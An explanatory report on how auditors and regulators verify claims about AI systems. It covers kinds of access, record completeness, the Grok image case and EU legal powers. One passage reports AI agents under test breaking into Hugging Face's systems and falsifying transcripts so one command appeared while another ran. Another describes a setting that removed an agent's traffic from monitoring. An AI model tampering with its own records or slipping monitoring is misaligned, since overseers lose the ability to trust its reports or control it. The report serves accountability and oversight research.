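# Auditor and Regulator Access to AI Systems: What Inspection, Exported Records and Outside Verification Can Establish

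## What does it mean to verify an AI system from outside?

In outside verification of an AI system, people who neither built the system nor run it check claims about it. A regulator may want to know whether a chatbot refuses requests for weapon designs. A company that buys an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending email) may want to know whether a person approves what the agent sends. In both cases, the organisation whose claim is in doubt starts out holding nearly all the evidence.

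That organisation may be the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, or the operator, which runs the system and usually writes its records. One company is often both. An auditor is an outside party that examines a claim and reports a conclusion, under a contract or a law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) divides outside auditors into those the audited organisation hires and those it does not, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. A hired auditor typically works to a contract that sets the scope of the audit in advance, which matters when reading its conclusions.

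*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses "verification" in a fairly narrow sense, to mean confirming whether a specific claim or property is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a system or a company, whether or not anybody has made a claim about it. The proposed audits include both. Because a company that claims very little leaves very little to verify, auditors would also judge companies against outside standards.

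### Claim, records, events and system

In a hypothetical image service, members of the public type a description and an AI system returns a picture. In one day the service receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Refused | Picture produced | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 0 | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| All requests | 60 | 930 | 10 | 1,000 |

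The provider claims that the service refuses all harmful requests. The claim is false, since the service produced a picture for 40 harmful requests. But the regulator does not have this table and sees only what the provider gives it.

Four things are easy to confuse here: the provider's claim, the records the provider offers to support it, the events of that day, and the system that caused them.

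Nobody can check the claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify what counts as harmful or which days it covers. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide whether the claim is true, and the rule for deciding. Each record must have a named writer and be available to the auditor. All of this must be in place before anyone reads the evidence. In Zhao's worked example, which uses records made up for teaching, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the firm's agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3 of a particular policy. This claim is much narrower, since it excludes emails without attachments and one approval may now cover a whole batch.

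The image provider's claim needs the same treatment. It might become "the system refused every request made that day that the content policy then in force classes as harmful." Without the reference to a policy, the provider could admit to the 40 pictures but say it never considered those requests harmful. The dispute would then be about what "harmful" means, which no record could settle.

A record is an entry that says an event occurred, and its value as evidence depends heavily on its source. One of the emails in Zhao's case went to a press address. The agent's own log contains a confirmation for that email, which the chat window recorded under an employee's account. The log of the server that issues permissions is complete for the period and contains no permission for the email. The agent's entry is therefore decent evidence that the chat window registered a confirmation, but it does not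 establish that the employee authorised sending that attachment to that recipient, which the firm's policy required, and no log could show what the employee understood at the time.

Records can also be false even when the operator is honest. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI and worked through about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The agents had found a way to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. All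 the falsification that the investigators saw was small in scale, but the agents under investigation had tampered with the record of their own conduct, and an operator could pass on such a transcript in good faith.

A regulator also needs to know which system the records describe. A refusal by the image service might come from the model itself, from a separate filter that scans requests for forbidden words, or from a human moderator. A log of 60 refusals looks the same in all three cases, but if the filter produced them and the provider replaces it next week, the log describes a system that is no longer in use. Zhao lists "the deployed agent is the one we documented" as a separate claim. The evidence for it is identifiers in the records of each run that match the documented versions of the model, the tools it may call, and controls such as approval steps. A provider could keep accurate and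 complete records and still mislead a regulator if they came from a stricter copy of the system that it ran for the regulator to see.

### Kinds of access

How much an auditor can examine depends on their access. Most of the vocabulary for describing access comes from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets it out for AI.

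With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs, but can't see the internals. An auditor could send the image service 50 harmful requests of its own and count the refusals. Cen and Alur regard this as the minimum access any auditor should have, partly because the answers can only have come from the system itself. But that system may not be the one that served the public the day before, and the auditor learns nothing from the 50 test requests about the 40 pictures already made. Researchers disagree about how much black-box testing can establish.

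Partial access, which the literature calls grey-box, adds some view of the internals, such as the probability a language model gave to each possible next word. These figures let an auditor distinguish a refusal that the model was nearly certain to give from one that it almost didn't give, though the two look identical to a user. Sources disagree about what counts as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues include a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box access. An audit report is therefore clearer if it lists what the auditor saw instead of naming only the category.

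Full internal access to a model, called white-box access, covers its weights (the numbers fixed in training), its activations (the values it computes while handling a request) and the ability to train it further. Further training can reveal abilities that ordinary use does not. If a little extra training gets the image model to draw what it used to refuse, the auditor has learned that the model already had the ability and that the refusals had left it in place.

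Access to documents and staff is another kind of internal access, and it concerns the organisation as much as the model. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access and include source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, approval emails, interviews and walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish. At the image service, an internal test report might show that the provider already knew its filter let some harmful requests through. An engineer might mention that the filter switches off under heavy load, which would not appear in any policy document. Financial auditors treat such conversations with caution. Asking company staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works, according to *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the audits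 of US public companies.

Auditors can gain on-site access by law or by agreement. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that European Union market surveillance authorities may enter and inspect business premises unannounced. In March 2026, by agreement, one METR employee spent three weeks at the AI company Anthropic, testing the software that monitors its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw found during the testing, in which changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and took it out of monitoring altogether. METR noted that some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

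Inspectors can check physical things too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes data centre visits where inspectors compare the serial numbers on restricted chips with those the company reported to the US government. It warns that companies can stage such visits, and cites the 2026 indictment of three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Even an honest visit has limits, because watching a procedure gives evidence only about the moment of watching, and people may work differently when watched (*AS 1105*).

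An evidence export is a bulk set of records, handed over with whatever the recipient needs to check it offline. The recipient gets no view of the system itself. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a format that would suit the image service. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, which has not endorsed it. Under the proposal, the system logs every request as an attempt before any safety check begins, and later logs exactly one outcome for each attempt: a refusal, a generation or an error. If the operator is honest, the export for the day in question would contain 1,000 attempts, 60 refusals, 930 generations and 10 errors, and the outcomes would add up to the number of attempts.

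Such an export would show the regulator that the service refuses some requests and how many refusals it logged, but it might well not expose the 40 harmful pictures. To protect privacy, the format replaces the text of each request with a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can directly read the original. It has an optional field for the type of harm, but defines that field only for refusals. Unless the operator adds extra information, the 40 harmful generations look just like the 890 harmless ones. Kamimura also says that the scheme cannot by itself detect a system that bypasses logging.

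These kinds of access differ in who chooses what the auditor looks at. An auditor with black-box access picks the inputs, while someone who receives an export gets the operator's selection and has to find out by other means whether it is fair. Brundage and colleagues include such differences in a scale of assurance levels for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

### Occurrence and completeness

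Auditors of company accounts faced this problem long before AI systems existed. They distinguish occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, from completeness, which means that every event that belongs in the record is there. *AS 1105* lists these as separate assertions that management makes, explicitly or implicitly, whenever it presents its accounts.

Occurrence and completeness need separate tests because the tests run in opposite directions, as the accountants' professional body ACCA explains to its students. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries in the sales ledger and looks for the invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders behind them. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the customer orders and looks for the matching entries in the ledger. Similarly, an auditor can show that a machine exists by picking it from the company's register and finding it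 on the factory floor. To discover that the register has left a machine out, the auditor has to pick a machine on the factory floor and look it up in the register.

Now suppose the image provider removes the entries for the 40 harmful pictures, or never writes them, and gives the regulator the other 960. The file holds 60 refusals, 890 pictures and 10 errors, and the totals still add up. All 960 events took place, so a test of occurrence will find nothing wrong, however large the sample. Every harmful request in the file ended in a refusal, as the provider claims.

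To catch the omission, the regulator would have to start from something outside the file, as an accountant starts from the customer orders. This could be an independent record, meaning a record of the same events kept by a party that the audited organisation does not control. *AS 1105* ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence that comes only from inside the company. It also tells auditors to test company-produced information for accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over these, before relying on it. For AI systems, an outside source may not exist. The customer and the bank have their own records of a sale, but Zhao observes that an AI agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, because the agent writes the log and nothing else records each of its actions.

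A claim about every request is much easier to refute than to confirm. A single harmful picture that the regulator can trace to the service on that day refutes the provider's claim, even if every other record is missing. Confirming the claim would take evidence that no harmful request went unrecorded, which a longer list of refusals does not provide. Where the available evidence can neither refute nor confirm the claim, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor should name the record that would have settled the matter.

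In Zhao's email case, the agent's log has a valid digital signature and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, the machine that every outgoing email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. Perhaps the log dropped an entry, or the agent sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log. A person using the same account may also have sent it, in which case the agent's log is complete.

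This fourth email raises three questions that apply to any evidence about an AI system. The first is whether anyone has changed the record since the operator finalized it. Auditors call the absence of such changes integrity, and cryptography can help a lot in checking it. The second is whether anyone has left anything out. The third is whether the system that the provider describes produced these events, or whether they came from a different version, another program or a person.

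## Why do regulators want evidence they can check themselves?

A regulator could avoid all three questions by taking the provider's word. The case for checking instead runs roughly as follows:

1. Providers control most of the information about their systems.
2. They gain from a favourable account of those systems.
3. They cannot safely publish much of the detail that would test the account.
4. People outside the company bear part of the harm if the account is wrong.
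5. So somebody independent, who can see the unpublished detail, should check it.

Providers control computing power and expertise as well as documents. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, says that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately held and that most of the researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them. An outsider who obtained every file might still lack the computing power and expertise needed to make sense of them. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that let outsiders in usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence what the outsiders examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

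A provider with something to sell can give a misleading account without lying, by running only the tests it expects to pass. Hatheway draws a comparison with drug companies, which run clinical trials of their own products but within a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. The comparison supports outside rules for testing more than it supports outside testers, since the drug company still runs the trial.

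Brundage and colleagues argue that making companies publish more cannot by itself produce well-founded trust, meaning trust that matches how safe a company really is. Companies have good reason to keep some details confidential. A full description of how a company guards its model weights, for example, would also help a thief. Other details mean little without expert interpretation. Readers can rarely tell from what a company publishes about its tests what the exact conditions were, whether the results would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Such material gives them no good basis for either trust or distrust. Brundage and colleagues want an arrangement like financial auditing, in which an outside expert sees the private material and publishes a conclusion.

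The argument is convincing about the limits of publication but less convincing as a case for auditors, because the public still has to trust the auditor. On the paper's scale, only the highest level of assurance lets auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

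Regulators have a role here because weak safeguards can harm outsiders. If the harm fell only on the company and on customers who had accepted the risk, contracts between them might be enough. In the case regulators now have most in mind, the victims had not accepted the risk, and many had probably never used the system.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the resulting images publicly on X. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that some of the images showed minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of Grok's acceptable use policy.

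The number of sexualised images Grok made is still uncertain. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported thousands by 12 January. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP's *Brasil ordena a X que impeça geração de "conteúdos sexualizados" por Grok* cites a far higher estimate of about three million sexualised images of women and children in 11 days, from the CCDH, a campaign group that often criticises X. Outsiders could count only the images they found on the site, so a complete count would have to come from the company.

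In mid-January the company said that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal", as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). This resembles the hypothetical image service's claim that it refuses all harmful requests, but the company added an exception. It said that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, which it would treat as a bug and fix. On that reading, every illegal picture counts as a bug, so no number of them could disprove the claim.

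X then announced that it had stopped its tool from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to Taylor Wessing, the change reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the separate Grok Assistant on X. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear.

Journalists tested the new curbs with only an ordinary user's access. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a journalist for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and had Grok remove the clothing. This worked in the app, on X and on Grok's website, which did not require an account. Nine reporters ran prompts for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and found that Grok still made such images when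 they warned it that the subjects did not consent. The curbs X announced did have some effect, since Grok's public account had stopped producing the same flood of images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

Regulators had begun demanding answers before X announced the curbs. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced the curbs, Ofcom welcomed the news, attributed it to X with the words "has said", and kept investigating. It then sent X legally binding requests for information, which companies must answer accurately, completely and on time or face fines. It also planned a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would run tests using accounts and devices that Ofcom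 managed. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation, lists the audit in its timeline of the case.

Even so, Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although the same company made both versions, because the UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers what users share with each other or find through a search. By 14 October, when it last updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to illegal content and had still made no finding about it. But it had discovered that some accounts with no age check could see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them, which X fixed once Ofcom raised it. The flaw had no direct connection to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom found it only because it was analysing evidence for the case.

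The European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January the Commission opened its own investigation. One issue is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment for Grok's functions before switching them on, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

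X assessed its own risks every year, as EU law requires. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, read the three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as managed. According to internal documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Neither outside testing nor a log of refusals could have revealed the team's size.

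The clearest account of what regulators could not confirm comes from Brazil. In January, its data protection authority, federal prosecutors and consumer protection agency jointly told X to deal with the images. X replied that it had removed thousands of posts, suspended hundreds of accounts and adopted security measures. On 11 February they rejected the reply because X had supplied no evidence, technical documentation or monitoring to show whether the measures worked (summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026)). The three bodies' own preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still producing the images.

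X's figures on removed posts may well have been accurate, but they didn't show whether Grok had stopped generating the images, which is what the authorities wanted to know. They gave X five business days to document that its fixes worked and ordered monthly reports. Brasil 247's *Grok continua sob acusação de graves violações na geração de imagens* reports that the consumer agency also asked for information it could verify, including how many items X had detected and deleted, its average response time and the technical criteria it applied. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) reports that X had admitted to weaknesses in a letter but argued that its Brazilian subsidiary, its parent company and xAI were legally separate. If a regulator accepts that argument, it may have authority only over a company that doesn't hold the evidence.

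People who design record formats cite the incident as their motivating example. Kamimura, whose organisation develops one, writes that outsiders could not verify whether Grok's refusals had occurred. That is true, but the pictures were on X, so anyone could see that the safeguards had failed without a log of refusals. Had Grok made the pictures in private chats, outsiders would have had only their own tests and whatever victims reported. The incident better supports the more modest claim that outsiders could not establish how many pictures Grok had made, what the safeguards had been before January, or whether the later fixes covered every version.

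### Objections and replies

Anyone who sees a company's secrets can leak them, and a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. For the most sensitive items, a few members of the audit team could work on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that no auditor may read directly. The auditors would then publish a redacted report.

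Redaction is another problem, because the company may want a say in what is published. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that a proposal that starts by reserving this right has already lost on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, expects in the same article that commercial and political considerations will decide what gets redacted. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues would partly address the problem by giving the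 full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, so that someone outside the company can see what the public version omits.

Cost is a simpler objection, and the replies to it are fairly weak. Hatheway suggests that governments and philanthropists could pay, perhaps with money from existing technology subsidies, but this does not show that the checks are worth the price. Hatheway answers critics who say that outside scrutiny will stifle innovation by arguing that people adopt technology they trust. He cites a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI, but the survey does not show that audits would make them less wary.

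There may not be enough competent auditors at any price. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. Yet by Hatheway's figures, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, at salaries that universities cannot match. Brundage and colleagues list the supply of auditors among the most urgent problems, and propose tiered accreditation and teams drawn from several organisations. Neither would create many experts quickly, so requiring every leading company to have an audit could produce many shallow audits for some years.

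Compulsory audits might also favour large companies. A company with thousands of employees can assign a team to deal with the auditors, while a start-up has to take engineers off its product. The proposal from Brundage and colleagues limits this burden by covering only frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and by reserving deeper audits for the companies closest to the frontier. But because that definition is based on capability, not size, a small company with a strong model would face the same baseline audit as a large one.

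The last objection is that a file that passes every check can mislead people who read too much into it. Kamimura acknowledges in the draft that a recorded refusal establishes only that somebody claimed a refusal and when, not that refusing was correct. In October 2026 Kamimura also withdrew a statement that the format's logging rule "prevents" an operator from recording only the safe requests. X's risk reports had the same weakness, because a regulator could have confirmed that every page was genuine and unaltered and still have learned nothing about Grok.

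Brundage and colleagues propose to deal with false confidence by attaching conditions to each audit finding. The finding would lapse when those conditions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. This works for people who read the conditions but doesn't help a customer who sees only the word "verified" on a website, and it is hard to see how any audit rule could fix that.

### Should government staff do the checking?

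The Grok affair supports the case for using government staff. Ofcom could compel answers and the Commission could order X to keep documents, powers that a private auditor working under a contract lacks. The audited company also doesn't pay officials' salaries, which removes one of the private auditor's main conflicts of interest. The Brazilian authorities needed no rare expertise to run their own tests on the simplest question, whether Grok would still undress people.

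Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly so that the public does not have to rely entirely on governments having the skill, staff and speed to examine the leading AI systems. Ofcom's experience gives some support to the worry about speed, though part of the delay came from the company's legal right to a fair hearing. The scope of the law also limited Ofcom. It had no authority over the standalone Grok service, and better-qualified staff would not have changed that.

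Government staff may also have their own priorities. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a review of new models before release, and one option would have put the National Security Agency and other security officials in charge. Hatheway objects that such a review could neglect matters like privacy and might have no power to stop a release, and that company executives would help design it. The US already has a government tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security. Hatheway would prefer a network of institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding. Without such funding, they could end up like METR, which gets computing credits and early access to models from the companies it evaluates.

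Brundage and colleagues suggest that private auditors examine AI companies while a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB oversees the auditors, under standards that need the government's final approval. That body could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation, but forcing an unwilling AI company to open its files would still take a law.

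## What may authorities demand under European Union law?

EU authorities can demand extensive access to AI systems, in some cases including source code, but EU law does much less to ensure that the records they receive are complete and unaltered.

The main statute is the AI Act of 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Authorities have different powers over models and systems. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and companies build it into many products. An AI system is the finished product, such as a chatbot.

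Most of the Act's duties on AI systems apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

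| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Commission powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties, older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

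Many older systems will remain exempt for longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. New copies of the same version also count as old. A company could therefore sell an unchanged hiring tool in 2029 without having to provide logs to anyone.

### Logs of high-risk systems

Suppose a software company sells a new tool that scores job applications. From December 2027, Article 12 of the Act requires the tool to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its life. The full text appears in *Article 12*, part of the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, or help the provider and its customers to monitor the tool in use. Article 12 doesn't specify which events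 those are or, as Zhao points out, which records would settle a given claim.

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Logs of these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An authority could use such a log to check whether a match was right. But Article 12 doesn't require the log to include inputs that matched nobody, so the log may not show how often the system missed a person it should have recognised.

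Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs, meaning logs in which an outsider can detect later changes. It does not mention signatures, hashes or any other protection against rewriting, and the Omnibus did not change its wording. Some designers of record formats read more into it. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the developer of a logging tool on a Commission discussion forum, argues that a log matters only when somebody outside the company tries to use it. On this view, the Act really requires records that a stranger can check without trusting the operator. This is a good reason to build such logs but a weak reading of the law, and the developer more or less concedes that the wording requires something else.

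The duty closest to protecting logs from tampering is in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This covers hackers but not an operator that edits its own log, because the operator is not a third party. Article 99 may deter operators from giving an authority an edited log. If the edit is detected, they risk a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for supplying misleading information.

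Technical standards might require more. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project, covers AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European one, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The "pr" marks a draft, which creates no such presumption. ISO/IEC 24970 would create none either unless the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission published the reference. In October 2026 Zhao described standards bodies as still drafting guidance on logging. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so providers could satisfy Article 12 in another way even if a standard required tamper-evident logs.

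Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses the system in its work, to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control. If the software company hosts the hiring tool, it will probably hold the logs. If an employer runs the tool on its own servers, the employer will hold them, and the software company may have nothing to hand over.

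Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. In the forum post's example, someone pulls a log 18 months after the event, by which time both companies might lawfully have deleted it. An authority could argue that the tool's purpose called for a longer period, but it could not recover the log. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years.

### Documents, data and source code

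If an authority suspects that the hiring tool marks down women, it can send the provider a reasoned request under Article 21 for all the information needed to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements, and for any logs the provider controls. It can also use the EU's general powers over product sellers on the employer, because the Act extends those powers to deployers.

*Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, then sets out how far the authority may go:

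1. It can have full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the tool, through a remote connection where appropriate. The access must be relevant to the authority's task and limited to what the task needs.
2. It can see the source code, but only on a reasoned request that meets two conditions. Access must be necessary to assess whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must have run out or proved insufficient.

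The order is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, and in this case it probably hinders the authority little. If the tool learned its bias from past hiring decisions, the authority should learn more from the training data and a set of test applications than from the code. Code matters more for checking whether a safeguard exists or whether a setting can switch off the log. In those cases the authority still has to work through the provider's own account first.

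Authorities can also examine a system without relying on the provider's account of it. Under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, they may acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. For an online service, an official could presumably sign up as an ordinary customer. A provider that keeps a stricter version of its system for regulators would then not know when to serve it, but the official would still have only black-box access.

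The hiring tool may run on another company's general-purpose model. If the authority can't proceed because it can't obtain information about that model, *Article 75* allows it to ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, to get the information. The Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

Since the Omnibus, national equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have had to apply to the market surveillance authority to see documents that companies keep under the Act. The market surveillance authority must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, Article 77 also lets them ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests.

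### Systems under the AI Office

The AI Office has sole charge of most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, as well as AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. It therefore oversees ChatGPT, while a national authority oversees a start-up's hiring tool built on an OpenAI model.

The hypothetical image service from earlier would come under the AI Office if it ran on the provider's own general-purpose model. It is probably not high-risk, so Article 12 would not require anyone to log its refusals. The same is true of many AI agents, since *Regulating AI Agents* finds that most of them count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones. In July 2026, however, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office a power that doesn't depend on risk class. The Office may order a company to provide access to its AI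 system, explain the system, and keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary. A retention order is most useful early, because it can't recover records that the company has already deleted or never made.

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 gives the AI Office a reason to use this power on image services. A service that was never meant to produce sexual images of real people still breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse. According to the law's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers will therefore need evidence that their safeguards work, much as Brazil's authorities demanded of X, but the law does not prescribe what kind.

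The AI Office can ask a company for information through a "simple request" or a formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined if it gives false information in reply. It must comply with a formal decision, and failing to do so on time can cost it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

Officials may also enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not demand the contents of the Office's case file. Officials may enter only premises in the EU, which seriously limits inspections of American AI companies, whose researchers and computers may be mostly elsewhere. The Office can demand documents wherever a company stores them, but it must rely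 on the company to find them.

If the Office finds a breach, it can recover the full cost of its work on the case from the company. This partly answers the objection that outside checks are too expensive for the public to fund.

### Platforms and personal data

Two older laws also give authorities access to the same systems. One is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has special rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these companies must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. Under Article 40, they must give regulators the data needed to check compliance, and must explain how their algorithms work and how they tested them. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also obtain internal data to study risks to society. A company can ask the regulator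 to amend a researcher's request on the ground that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

Article 69 of the DSA allows the Commission to inspect premises and to require explanations of a company's IT systems, algorithms and data handling. Article 72 allows it to monitor companies whether or not it suspects a breach. For this purpose, the Commission may order access to databases and algorithms, require a company to retain documents, and appoint outside experts. It has required X to retain documents relating to Grok. The AI Office's new powers of access and retention closely follow Article 72.

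For an AI system inside a large platform, the AI Office is supposed to start from the risk assessments and audits that the platform already produces under the DSA. This saves work, but X's annual risk reports had omitted Grok. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, authorities may also use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The Commission might therefore obtain a document about a chatbot's faulty safeguards in a DSA case and have to request it again under the AI Act.

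Data protection authorities have had broad powers since 2018, with no threshold of size or risk. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them order a company to provide any information they need for their tasks, carry out data protection audits, and obtain access to all the personal data and other information they need. They may also enter premises to reach data-processing equipment, subject to national and EU procedural law, and restrict or ban the processing. Until the high-risk duties begin, these may well be the strongest powers any European authority has over a system like the hiring tool, since job applications are full of personal data. They are less useful for checking whether a chatbot refuses to help design weapons, because that has little to do with personal data.

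Under the AI Act, member states must also assign market surveillance of high-risk systems used in policing, border control and the courts to their data protection authority or to a body with similar guarantees of independence.

### General-purpose models

Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models as such. In May 2026 it still depended on developers to give it access voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access.

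Since August the Commission has been able to compel access, but it has to take the steps roughly in order, starting with a request for documents. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces the rule that the Commission may ask for the documentation a provider must keep, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. An alert from the Commission's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt such an investigation. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's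 *Article 92*.

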